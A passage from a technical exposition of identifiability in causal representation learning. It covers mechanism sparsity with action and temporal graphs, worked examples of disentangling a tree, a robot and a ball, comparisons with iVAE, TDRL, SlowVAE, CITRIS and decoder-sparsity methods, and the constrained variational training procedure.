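is nonzero. The product $S(\mathbf 1 - S)^\top$ counts, for each pair, the actions that affect $i$ but not $j$. If the count is 1 or more, the bracket is zero or negative, and the plus sign turns negative numbers into zeros.

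For the temporal graph, the same test applies to both rows and columns: every parent of $i$ must also be a parent of $j$, and every child of $i$ a child of $j$. (The children of a variable are the variables that it directly influences.)

Two models are *a-consistent* if they give the same distribution of observations, their action graphs match after reordering, and the map between their variables preserves $G^a$. They are *z-consistent* if the same holds for the temporal graph, with a map that passes both tests. The theorems for actions and for time establish a-consistency and z-consistency, respectively.

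Inverting a graph-preserving map, or applying one after another, gives another graph-preserving map. The guaranteed zeros are therefore the same whether we express the true variables through the learned ones or the other way round. Under the theorems' conditions, the learned graph is the true graph with its variables reordered, so we can apply the rule to the learned graph, without seeing the true one, to find which learned variables are guaranteed to be unmixed.

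### One action that moves only the robot

In the scene with the tree, robot and ball, suppose only the remote control is informative. With the objects in that order,

$$G^a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} * & * & * \\ 0 & * & 0 \\ * & * & * \end{pmatrix},$$

where a star marks a dependence that the rule does not exclude. The control affects the robot but neither of the other objects, so the robot's position depends on one learned coordinate alone. No action affects the tree or the ball. Their sets of actions are empty, and an empty set is contained in every other set, so the rule excludes nothing in their rows.

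The isolation of the robot works in one direction only. Suppose, to keep the algebra simple, that the tree and the ball take new independent positions at every step, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Consider a learned model in which

$$\begin{aligned} z_T &= \hat z_T \cos \hat z_R - \hat z_B \sin \hat z_R, \\ z_R &= \hat z_R, \\ z_B &= \hat z_T \sin \hat z_R + \hat z_B \cos \hat z_R . \end{aligned}$$

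This rotates the pair of tree and ball by an angle equal to the robot's position. Rotating such a pair by any angle leaves its distribution unchanged, so the model fits perfectly, and it still has a single action edge. The coordinate $\hat z_R$ gives the robot's exact position, so it is good enough for tracking the robot. But changing $\hat z_R$ in the learned model while holding the other coordinates fixed also rotates the tree and the ball, so it can't be used to simulate moving the robot alone.

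### Three actions with overlapping targets

An action does not have to affect a single variable to be useful. Lachapelle and colleagues consider three actions that each affect two of three variables:

$$G^a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} * & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & * & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & * \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two variables both respond to action 1. But only the first responds to action 2, and only the second responds to action 3, so neither can depend on the other's coordinate. The same holds for the other two pairs, so all three variables separate.

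The effects must still vary enough to meet the condition of sufficient influence. In the example that Lachapelle and colleagues work out, the variables are Gaussian with a fixed variance and the means

$$a_1 + a_2, \qquad a_1^2 + a_3, \qquad a_2^2 + a_3^2 .$$

Up to a constant factor, the effect of a small change in $a_1$ is $(1, 2a_1, 0)$. At $a_1 = 0$ this is $(1, 0, 0)$, and at $a_1 = 1$ it is $(1, 2, 0)$. These two vectors are not parallel, so they span the space of the action's two targets. If every mean were a weighted sum of the actions, the effect of each action would always point in the same direction, and the theorem would no longer apply even though the graph would be the same.

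The condition is harder to meet when each action only indicates whether an experiment is on or off. If the variables don't depend on the past, switching an experiment on changes the distribution in just one way, which isn't enough to meet the condition when the experiment has two targets. Lachapelle and colleagues describe two ways to meet it. One is to let the effect depend on the past, for example when an experiment switches off the usual dynamics of its targets. The other is to run several experiments known to have the same targets, even if the targets themselves are unknown.

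Overlapping targets can also reduce the number of actions needed. If each action has only one target, fully separating six variables by the rule takes six actions, because the rule excludes no mixing for a variable that no action affects. With overlapping targets, four actions are enough. Four actions form six different pairs, so each variable can respond to a different pair, and the rule excludes all mixing because no pair contains another. However, each action then has three targets, and its effects must vary in three independent directions.

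### The tree, the robot and the ball over time

Now leave out the remote control and use only the temporal graph from the original scene, in which the robot can hit the tree and the ball can hit both:

$$G^z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tree's only parent is the tree itself. The robot's parents are the tree and the robot, and the ball's parents are all three objects. Each set contains the one before it, so the test on parents excludes only the entries below the diagonal. For children the order is reversed. The ball influences only itself, the robot influences itself and the ball, and the tree influences everything, so the test on children excludes the entries above the diagonal:

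$$C_{\text{parents}} = \begin{pmatrix} * & * & * \\ 0 & * & * \\ 0 & 0 & * \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_{\text{children}} = \begin{pmatrix} * & 0 & 0 \\ * & * & 0 \\ * & * & * \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the diagonal passes both tests, so all three objects separate. Camera footage is enough for this, without a record of the control signals, as long as the temporal influences vary sufficiently.

Suppose the robot is now programmed to follow the ball. This adds an edge from the ball to the robot:

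$$G^z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} * & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & * & * \\ 0 & * & * \end{pmatrix}.$$

The robot and the ball now have the same parents (all three objects) and the same children (the robot and the ball). Neither test can distinguish them, so they may stay mixed. The tree remains separate because the other two have parents it lacks, and it has a child they lack, itself.

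### Using both graphs at once

If the conditions hold for actions and for time, a dependence has to pass the tests for both graphs. In the scene where the robot follows the ball, bringing back the remote control leaves only the stars that appear in both patterns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} * & * & * \\ 0 & * & 0 \\ * & * & * \end{pmatrix} \;\text{and}\; \begin{pmatrix} * & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & * & * \\ 0 & * & * \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{give} \quad \begin{pmatrix} * & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & * & 0 \\ 0 & * & * \end{pmatrix}.$$

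The control isolates the robot, and the temporal graph isolates the tree. One possible dependence remains, of the ball's position on the robot's coordinate.

A further argument excludes the dependence that the rule leaves open here. For a fixed past and a fixed robot coordinate, the ball's position is a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function of the ball's own learned coordinate, because the whole map is invertible. Robot and ball are independent given the past in both models, so this function must turn the same learned distribution into the same true distribution whatever the robot's coordinate is. Only one increasing function and one decreasing function can do that, and a continuous map can't switch between them as the robot's coordinate changes. The function is therefore the same for every position of the robot, and all three objects separate.

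Applying this argument to each variable in turn gives complete disentanglement in every system that meets the theorems' conditions and has no two variables with exactly the same actions, parents and children. It does not separate the tree from the ball in the scene where only the control was informative, because those two objects had the same actions, parents and children. The false model turned both at once.

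### The graphical criterion

The guarantee was originally all or nothing. In the 2022 conference version, Lachapelle and colleagues required the true graph to meet a graphical criterion. In a slightly simplified form, which Lachapelle and colleagues prove equivalent in the journal version, it says that for every latent variable $i$,

$$\Big(\bigcap_{j \in \mathrm{Ch}_i^z} \mathrm{Pa}_j^z\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcap_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}_i^z} \mathrm{Ch}_j^z\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcap_{\ell \in \mathrm{Pa}_i^a} \mathrm{Ch}_\ell^a\Big) = \{i\}.$$

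Here $\mathrm{Pa}$ stands for parents and $\mathrm{Ch}$ for children, in the temporal graph $z$ or the action graph $a$. If a variable has no parents or children of some kind, the corresponding bracket contains all the variables.

The formula restates the rule. The first bracket contains the variables that influence everything $i$ influences, the second those that share all of $i$'s parents, and the third those that respond to every action that affects $i$. The variables in all three brackets are the coordinates that variable $i$ may depend on, given by row $i$ of $C$. The criterion requires $i$ to be the only one.

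In the original temporal graph, the robot's children are the robot and the ball. Their parents are {tree, robot} and {tree, robot, ball}, so their shared parents are the tree and the robot. The robot's parents are the tree and the robot. Their children are {tree, robot, ball} and {robot, ball}, so their shared children are the robot and the ball. The robot passes the criterion because it is the only variable in both shared sets. The tree passes because it is its own only parent and one of its own children, so its set of shared parents contains only the tree. The ball passes because it is its own only child and one of its own parents, so its set of shared children contains only the ball. In the graph where the robot follows the ball, the robot's two sets have both the robot and the ball in common, so the criterion fails.

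In such a case, the conference theorem still guaranteed recovery of the graph, up to the order of the variables, but it didn't guarantee separation of any variable, so even a clearly distinguishable tree might have stayed mixed with the others. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien removed the criterion for the linear case later in 2022. The journal version removed it for nonlinear maps, which required defining graph-preserving functions. All three versions exclude instantaneous effects.

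The pattern of mixing matters more than the label "partial disentanglement", which with ten variables applies even if only one of the pattern's hundred entries is guaranteed to be zero. Some mixing is harmless. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien point out that we usually can't recover the axes in which an object's position is measured, but can often separate the object from the others. If a ball rolls on a floor, its two coordinates tend to have the same causes and effects. Mixing them only changes the axes used to describe the ball's position, but a model that mixes them with a robot's coordinates has failed to separate two objects.

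### How restrictive is it to forbid mutual influence?

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a temporal graph meets the criterion whenever every variable depends on its own past and no two variables directly influence each other. Each variable is then one of its own parents and one of its own children. Another variable could pass both tests only by being both a parent and a child of the first, which the condition rules out.

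The condition allows longer loops, such as one variable influencing a second, the second a third, and the third the first. It also allows many edges. Ten variables can have 55 of the 100 possible edges, with one from each variable's own past and one for each of the 45 pairs.

Requiring each variable to depend on its own past is a mild restriction for positions and other quantities that change gradually. Forbidding mutual influence is much stricter. In mechanics, a ball pushes back on a robot with the same force that the robot applies to it, so a heavy ball slows the robot down. The original scene meets the condition only because its graph omits this effect, along with any effect on the tree. Mutual influence is also common in biology. Predators reduce the number of prey, scarce prey in turn limit the number of predators, and two genes can each suppress the other. If such a pair has no other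 connections, all four possible edges are present and the temporal graph permits any mixing of the two.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and mutual influence does less harm in a larger system. Take five weights in a ring, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. Each weight's next position depends on its own past and on its two neighbours, and every influence between neighbours is mutual. The parents of the five weights are

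$$\{5,1,2\}, \quad \{1,2,3\}, \quad \{2,3,4\}, \quad \{3,4,5\}, \quad \{4,5,1\}.$$

These five sets are different but equal in size, so none contains another, and the graph meets the criterion. In an open chain of four weights, the first has parents $\{1,2\}$ and the second has parents $\{1,2,3\}$. The second set contains the first, so the criterion fails. But no two weights have identical sets, so the argument from independence still separates all four, provided the influences vary enough for the theorem to apply. Ordinary springs, whose force is proportional to their stretch, do not provide that variation by themselves.

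Two variables are therefore hard to separate when they have the same place in the network of influences. For example, two interacting animals may become distinguishable once the model includes a food source that only one of them uses, or an experiment that affects only one.

### Why the number of edges is a poor guide

The worked examples show that having few edges is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating every variable. The action graph for the remote control has one of three possible edges and leaves the tree and the ball mixed, while the graph with overlapping targets has six of nine and separates every variable.

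We can calculate how much one action contributes. If it affects $k$ of $d$ variables, none of the $k$ affected variables can depend on the coordinates of the $d - k$ unaffected ones. The action therefore excludes

$$k(d-k)$$

entries of $C$. Among ten variables, an action with one target excludes nine entries, and an action with five targets excludes 25. An action with nine targets excludes nine again, and an action that affects all ten variables excludes none, just like an action that affects nothing.

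The arrangement of the actions' targets also matters, because several actions may exclude the same entries. Ten copies of an action with the same five targets exclude no more than one copy does. But if each of ten actions affects all ten variables except one, and each leaves out a different variable, they separate all ten variables even though the graph has 90 of its 100 possible edges. Random graphs are rarely arranged this well, and in Lachapelle and colleagues' simulations, the sparsest and densest random action graphs leave the most variables mixed.

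Dense graphs also require more varied effects, which this count does not include. An action with nine targets must have effects that vary in nine independent directions, while an action with one target only has to have an effect. Experimenters would often do better with a few targets per experiment, chosen so that any two variables differ in which experiments affect them.

So the true graph must lack edges in useful places, but it can have many edges elsewhere. Choosing the sparsest model that fits still works for the graph with 90 edges, because under the sufficient influence assumption, every model that fits perfectly with 90 edges separates the variables.

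## How does mechanism sparsity compare with other assumptions that identify hidden variables?

Every method for recovering hidden variables has to rule out models that fit the data with mixed coordinates, such as the average position of two robots and the gap between them. Mechanism sparsity rules them out because they need extra edges. Other methods rely on assumptions such as distributions that change, variables that never influence one another, labelled experiments, or decoders in which each variable affects few pixels. Some of these assumptions work where sparsity fails, but several fail under Gaussian noise of constant size, a common case that sparsity can handle.

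### Distributions that change

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that the latent variables are independent given an observed label, and that their distribution changes with the label. The label can be a class, a time index, an environment or an earlier observation. Their method, iVAE, is an identifiable version of the variational autoencoder, a neural network that encodes data as latent variables and decodes them back into data.

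Two independent Gaussian variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ show why changes help. In the coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$, turned by 45 degrees,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(u_1, u_2) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(z_2) - \operatorname{Var}(z_1)}{2} .$$

If both variances are 1, the covariance between the rotated coordinates is zero and the rotated model fits. In a second environment where the second variance is 4, the covariance is 1.5, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent and the rotated model fails. But if only the means differ between environments, the covariance is zero in all of them, and adding more environments cannot rule out the rotated model.

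The general theorem covers $n$ variables from the exponential family, each with $k$ parameters that depend on the label. It requires $nk + 1$ label values at which the parameters differ in $nk$ independent directions. For example, three objects with Gaussian positions whose means and variances both change require seven environments. Under some smoothness conditions, iVAE then recovers every variable up to order and an invertible rescaling. However, Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, iVAE recovers them only up to a linear mixture.

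On simulated data with five latent variables and 40 segments, each with its own distribution, iVAE achieved a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above 0.95. The MCC is the average correlation between the true and learned variables after the best one-to-one matching. Three autoencoders that ignored the segment labels recovered the variables poorly.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, bring this idea to sequences. In their method, TDRL, the previous state plays the part of the label. They assume an invertible decoder and latent variables that are independent given the past, as Lachapelle and colleagues do, but the temporal graph can be full. Let $\eta_i = \log p(z_i^t \mid z^{t-1})$. For each variable $i$, they form two vectors of derivatives, with one entry for each earlier variable $j$:

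$$\frac{\partial^2 \eta_i}{\partial z_i^t \, \partial z_j^{t-1}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial^3 \eta_i}{(\partial z_i^t)^2 \, \partial z_j^{t-1}} .$$

This gives $2n$ vectors for $n$ variables. TDRL recovers each variable up to order and rescaling if these vectors are linearly independent as functions of the previous state, meaning that no weighted sum of them is always zero unless every weight is zero.

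### Why constant Gaussian noise is a special case

Suppose each variable is Gaussian, with a mean $\mu_i(z^{t-1})$ that depends on the past and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ that doesn't. Up to a constant,

$$\eta_i = -\frac{\big(z_i^t - \mu_i(z^{t-1})\big)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \eta_i}{(\partial z_i^t)^2} = -\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial^3 \eta_i}{(\partial z_i^t)^2 \, \partial z_j^{t-1}} = 0 .$$

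The second derivative is a constant, so differentiating it again gives zero. Half of the $2n$ vectors are therefore zero, so the condition fails however complicated the means are. Yao and colleagues show that the ambiguity is real, so a better proof would not help. If we divide each variable by the standard deviation of its noise and then rotate the axes by any angle, the new variables are still independent given the past.

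The mixed derivative in their condition is not zero, though:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \eta_i}{\partial z_i^t \, \partial z_j^{t-1}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} \frac{\partial \mu_i}{\partial z_j^{t-1}} .$$

This is an entry of the Hessian used in the sparsity proof, and that proof needs no third derivative. The 2022 conference paper by Lachapelle and colleagues gives a linear version of the proof. It starts from an adapted version of the iVAE theorem, which leaves the hidden variables mixed together, and then uses the sparse graph to separate them.

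Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with the tree, the robot and the ball, without the remote control and with only one step of memory. The noise has constant variance, and the next means are

$$\begin{aligned} \mu_T &= z_T + \tfrac12 z_T^2, \\ \mu_R &= z_R + \tfrac13 z_T^3 + \tfrac12 z_R^2, \\ \mu_B &= z_B + \tfrac14 z_T^4 + \tfrac13 z_R^3 + \tfrac12 z_B^2 . \end{aligned}$$

Their derivatives with respect to the earlier positions are

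$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + z_T & 0 & 0 \\ z_T^2 & 1 + z_R & 0 \\ z_T^3 & z_R^2 & 1 + z_B \end{pmatrix} .$$

No weighted sum of the six nonzero entries is zero for all positions, so six well-chosen past states give matrices that span all six dimensions. That is sufficient influence in its Gaussian form, and the graph separates all three objects. (Nobody should take these formulas for laws of motion, since the positions would soon run off to infinity.)

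Neither set of conditions implies the other. Sparsity can't separate anything in a full graph, while TDRL can if the noise varies suitably. TDRL also handles one step of memory without restricting the mechanisms to a family such as the Gaussian. Lachapelle and colleagues object that strongly varying noise is implausible in a nearly deterministic scene, such as the robot scene. That seems right for well-built machines but is less convincing for populations or prices, whose fluctuations often grow with their size.

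Yao and colleagues tested TDRL on simulated data that suits it, with noise whose variance depends on the past, and it reached an MCC of 0.954. It also recovered the cart's position and the pole's angle from videos of CartPole under six strengths of gravity. Changes between environments or some kinds of non-Gaussian noise can supply variation that a single environment lacks. For linear dynamics in which every variable has at least one cause, noise with density proportional to $e^{-\lambda |\epsilon|^\beta}$ supplies enough variation if $\beta > 2$ and $\beta \neq 3$.

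Researchers are still extending this approach. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) applies it to gene activity under different perturbations. Its theorem again requires enough different environments, and the method recovers one group of latent variables up to order and scale but another only up to a linear mixture. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses shifts in diffusion, the random part of the motion, for systems in continuous time. *Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) uses changing distributions for systems with both instantaneous and lagged effects.

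### Variables with independent histories

A much older simplifying assumption is that each hidden variable depends only on its own past. In the notation of mechanism sparsity, $G^z$ then has ones only on its diagonal.

*Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) turns this into a training task called permutation contrastive learning (PCL). A neural network learns to distinguish short windows of real data from windows whose time order has been scrambled. For pairs of observations, its score is a sum with one term per learned coordinate, and each term compares that coordinate's values at the two times. If the true variables have independent histories, the best possible score is a sum of this kind in the true coordinates, whereas mixed coordinates generally need terms that combine several of them. The proof requires the dependence over time to be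 strong enough and to differ from that of a Gaussian process. For Gaussian sources, PCL undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, make a more specific assumption about how variables move. Their method, SlowVAE, gives the change in each variable a density proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\, |z_i^t - z_i^{t-1}|^\alpha\big), \qquad \alpha < 2 .$$

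Most changes are then small and a few are large. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of a joint change depends on the sum of its absolute values. If one robot moves by 1 and the other stays still, the sum is 1. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same move changes both coordinates by about 0.71, for a sum of 1.41, so the rotated model assigns it too low a probability. With $\alpha = 2$, the Gaussian case, we add squares instead, and both sums are 1.

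The evidence for such jumps is good. Klindt and colleagues measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube and driving videos, and $\alpha \approx 0.5$ fitted best. Their theorem recovers the variables up to order and sign, a stronger guarantee than usual, but it assumes that the model has exactly the right $\alpha$ and $\lambda$.

The same measurements undermine the assumption of independence. An object that moves often changes both its position and its apparent size, so the two don't change independently. In the robot scene, the assumption would rule out every collision. Mechanism sparsity allows variables to influence each other and can still use a diagonal graph when there is one.

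SlowVAE is not a special case of the sparsity theory, because its densities have a sharp point or an infinite second derivative at zero change, while the general sparsity theorems require continuous second derivatives. SlowVAE also needs only one step of memory and no actions, a setting that the general temporal theorem excludes when there are two or more variables.

### Few changes or few causes?

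"Sparse change" can also mean that most variables keep exactly the same value from one observation to the next. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images in which $k$ of $d$ variables take new, independent values and the others stay fixed. The learner is given $k$ but not which variables changed.

Let $S$ be the set of variables that the two images share. The theorem requires that, for every variable $i$, two randomly drawn pairs can have shared sets whose only common member is $i$. With three variables and one change per pair, the possible shared sets are

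$$\{1,2\}, \quad \{1,3\}, \quad \{2,3\} .$$

Any two of these shared sets have exactly one variable in common, and each variable is the one in common for some pair of sets, so all three variables can be separated. If the robot and the ball only ever change together, every shared set contains both or neither, and the condition fails. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that this condition resembles their own graphical criterion, which also isolates a variable by intersecting sets.

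The condition is strict because two shared sets of size $d - k$ must overlap in at least $d - 2k$ variables. With ten variables, the overlap can be a single variable only if at least five change in each pair. Intersecting more than two shared sets would probably allow fewer changes, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

In practice, Locatello and colleagues don't need to know $k$. For each pair of images, they measure how much each learned coordinate changes, and treat a coordinate as shared if its change is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest changes. They trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets and found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled variables reliably.

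Mechanism sparsity restricts how many influences there are, rather than how many variables change at each step. In the robot scene, random variation moves every object a little at every step. No two frames share the exact value of any variable, so the method of Locatello and colleagues cannot work, but the graph of influences is as sparse as before. Conversely, data that suit their method can violate the sparsity theory. If exactly one of three variables changes, then learning that the tree changed tells us that the robot and the ball did not. This violates the requirement of Lachapelle and colleagues that the variables be independent given the previous image.

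### Known targets and binary interactions

Experiments can identify variables more directly if someone records what each one changed. *CITRIS* (2022) uses sequences of images in which every step is labeled with the variables that an intervention targeted. An intervention may be soft, meaning that it changes a mechanism without cutting the variable off from its causes (see the survey *Causal Machine Learning*, 2022). A variable may also have several dimensions, such as the coordinates of one object.

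Since the labels give the targets, the learner already knows the action graph and doesn't have to search for a sparse one. Variables that the interventions always target together can't be separated from each other, and neither can variables that they never target. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* requires that, for any two variables, some intervention targets exactly one of them.

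Even then, *CITRIS* guarantees recovery only of the minimal causal variable, which it defines as the part of a variable that depends on the intervention. If the ball's position and colour count as one variable, and the interventions only move the ball, the method can recover the position, but information about the colour may end up elsewhere in the learned model. Similarly, an action graph alone does not identify variables that no action affects.

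iCITRIS, an extension of CITRIS, allows instantaneous effects, which the main sparsity theorems exclude. It still requires known intervention targets, and the interventions must remove the instantaneous influences on the variables they target. Lachapelle and colleagues suspect that such interventions might also be enough to allow instantaneous effects in their own theory, but have not proved it.

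Target labels are easy to record in a simulator, but laboratories rarely have them in the required form. For example, a biologist who switches off a gene knows which gene it was, but not which latent variables this affects. Mechanism sparsity can use such an experiment without these labels, provided its effects are sparse and varied enough.

BISCUIT, a 2023 method from Lippe and colleagues, avoids target labels in another way. As Lachapelle and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that an action influences each variable only through a binary quantity. For example, a robot gripper's commanded position may affect a ball only through whether the gripper touches it. The learner needs a record of the commands, but not of which object the gripper touched. The assumption suits switches and contact better than forces that vary smoothly, such as the pull of an approaching magnet.

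### Restrictions on the decoder

All the approaches so far restrict how the latent variables behave and leave the decoder almost free. Zheng and colleagues (2022) do the opposite by assuming structural sparsity of the decoder, meaning that each latent variable affects a limited and distinctive set of observed values. They reuse many of the proof strategies from the 2022 paper on mechanism sparsity.

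*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) generalizes this result and several related ones. In that paper, "mechanism" refers to how latent variables produce an observation, not how they influence one another over time.

One of their criteria closely resembles the rule for action graphs, with pixels in place of actions. Each latent variable has a set of pixels that change when the variable changes slightly, and for any two variables, neither set may contain the other. For example, some pixel must respond to the robot but not the ball, and another to the ball but not the robot. The learned decoder must also be at least as sparse as the true one, and a further condition excludes accidental cancellations.

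The objects in the robot scene can meet this criterion even if their pixels partly overlap. A lamp violates it, because its list contains all the others. Matthes and colleagues also consider a stricter criterion, in which different variables affect entirely separate pixels, and a direct comparison of sparsity, in which the true coordinates must give a sparser decoder than any mixture of them. They describe the direct comparison as intractable to optimize and study a simpler training objective instead.

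These proofs allow almost any distribution of the latent variables, so they still hold if a robot strikes a ball within one frame or a gust of wind moves both at once. They also don't need a time order, actions or labels. This approach looks like a better starting point than mechanism sparsity for collections of separate objects, but a worse one for lighting, camera angle or machine settings, which can affect every measurement.

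*Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024) assumes the strictest form of decoder sparsity, in which each observed value depends on just one latent variable. This could be reasonable for a temperature map in which each location belongs to one regional pattern, but not for ordinary images with shadows and reflections. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) notes that the work on mechanism sparsity leaves the decoder dense, and combines sparse dynamics with a sparse decoder.

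### Choosing an assumption

Other assumptions also require variety in the data. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) observes that some form of sufficient influence or variability recurs throughout causal representation learning, from iVAE to methods based on interventions. In practice, the choice of assumption depends on which kind of variety the data contain and what else was recorded with them. In the table, "scale" means any invertible rescaling of a single variable.

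| Assumption | Data needed | Instantaneous effects allowed? | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mechanisms | Sequences, or observations with actions | No | Order and scale, plus any mixing the graph permits |
| Distribution changes with a label (iVAE) | Observations with labels | No | Order and scale; a linear mixture if only Gaussian means change |
| Sufficiently varied dynamics (TDRL) | Sequences, optionally from several environments | No | Order and scale; rotations if Gaussian noise has constant variance |
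| Independent histories (PCL) | Sequences | No | Order and scale; a linear mixture for Gaussian sources |
| Independent histories with rare large jumps (SlowVAE) | Pairs of consecutive observations | No | Order and sign |
| Some variables stay fixed | Pairs of observations | No | Order and scale |
| Known intervention targets (CITRIS) | Sequences with target labels | Only in iCITRIS | Whatever the interventions don't affect or distinguish |
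| Binary interactions (BISCUIT) | Sequences with actions | No | Order and scale |
| Sparse decoder | Observations alone | Yes | Order and scale, plus mixing within a group of variables |

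## How is a sparse latent graph learned from data, and how is success measured?

The theorems concern a model that fits the data perfectly with no more edges than the true graph, but they don't give a procedure for finding one. Training has to find the variables and the graph together, because which edges are necessary depends on the model's coordinates. Lachapelle and colleagues train a variational autoencoder in which the graph's edges can be switched on and off, and they gradually lower the number of edges that may stay on.

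### The networks and the objective

The encoder takes a single image and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable. Besides the decoder, the model has a network for each variable's mechanism, which predicts the mean of the variable's next value from earlier latent variables and actions. The random variation around this mean is Gaussian, with a learned variance that doesn't depend on the past.

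Ideally, training would maximize the probability that the model assigns to the data. Computing that probability means adding up every possible sequence of latent values, which isn't feasible. Training therefore maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[\log \hat p(x^t \mid z^t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^t \mid x^t)\,\big\|\,\hat p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t})\big)\big] \Big).$$

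Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, and both averages are over latent values drawn from it. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild each image from its latent values. The second term penalizes bad predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. If the mechanisms predict that the robot will be at 2 metres and the encoder then infers 3 metres from the next image, the penalty is high.

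### Edges that switch on and off

Every possible edge has a mask, a number that is 1 when the edge is on and 0 when it is off. The mechanism for variable $i$ multiplies its inputs by the masks in row $i$ of the learned graph, so an input whose edge is off has no effect. Each mask is random, with a learned parameter $\gamma_{ij}$ that sets its probability of being on:

$$P(\hat G_{ij} = 1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\gamma_{ij}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_{ij}}} .$$

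One way to draw such a mask is to pick $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute $L = \log u - \log(1-u)$, and switch the edge on if $\gamma_{ij} + L > 0$. But this switch jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative with respect to $\gamma_{ij}$ is zero almost everywhere, and training by gradients gets no information about whether the edge is useful. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve,

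$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\big((\gamma_{ij} + L)/c\big),$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. The result is usually close to 0 or 1, but it changes gradually with $\gamma_{ij}$, so training can raise the probability of edges that improve predictions.

### From a penalty to a limit

Without some pressure towards sparsity, the model has no reason to switch an edge off. The 2022 conference version by Lachapelle and colleagues subtracts a penalty for each edge and maximizes

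$$\text{ELBO} - \alpha_z \|\hat G^z\|_0 - \alpha_a \|\hat G^a\|_0 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the ones in a graph. The coefficients $\alpha_z$ and $\alpha_a$ are hard to choose. Suppose that removing the edge from the robot to the ball would lower the ELBO by 0.3. A coefficient of 0.5 removes this edge and a coefficient of 0.1 keeps it, but nobody knows the 0.3 in advance, and it changes with the amount of noise in the system.

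Later that year, Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien replaced the penalty with a limit $\beta$ on the expected number of edges, which the journal version keeps:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[\text{ELBO}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{sigmoid}(\gamma_{ij}) \le \beta .$$

The average is over random masks, and the sum covers all possible edges in the graphs being learned. A limit of seven edges means the same thing in every system, so it is easier to choose and adjust than a penalty coefficient.

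To enforce the limit, the method uses the Lagrangian

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ELBO}] - \alpha \Big( \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{sigmoid}(\gamma_{ij}) - \beta \Big), \qquad \alpha \ge 0 .$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ acts as a penalty coefficient that the program adjusts by itself. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Encode a batch of data and draw latent values from the encoder's distributions.
2. Draw a mask for every edge, predict the latent values with the masked mechanisms, and rebuild the images with the decoder.
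3. Adjust the networks and the edge parameters $\gamma$ to increase the Lagrangian.
4. Increase $\alpha$ in proportion to the number of edges above the limit. If the expected number is within the limit, reset $\alpha$ to zero.
5. Lower $\beta$ if it has not yet reached its final value.

The reset matters because $\alpha$ may have grown over thousands of steps. If it stayed large after the model met the limit, it would keep removing edges that the model needs.

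The limit starts at the number of possible edges and falls linearly to its final value over the first 150,000 of 300,000 training steps. With ten latent variables and a final limit of ten temporal edges, it falls from 100 to 10, or by one edge about every 1,700 steps. The slow decline gives the networks time to adjust. Early in training the coordinates are still arbitrary mixtures, so edges that look useless then may be needed later.

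### Where training can miss the target

The theorems assume that the learned distribution exactly matches the true one. A finite dataset can't guarantee this, and the networks and the training procedure add further errors.

The trained mechanisms are Gaussian with constant variance, a narrower class than the general theorems allow. In the simulations, the mechanisms also depend on just one previous time step, while the general temporal theorem requires dependence on more than one if there are no actions. For purely temporal data, the simulations therefore test the Gaussian version of the theory.

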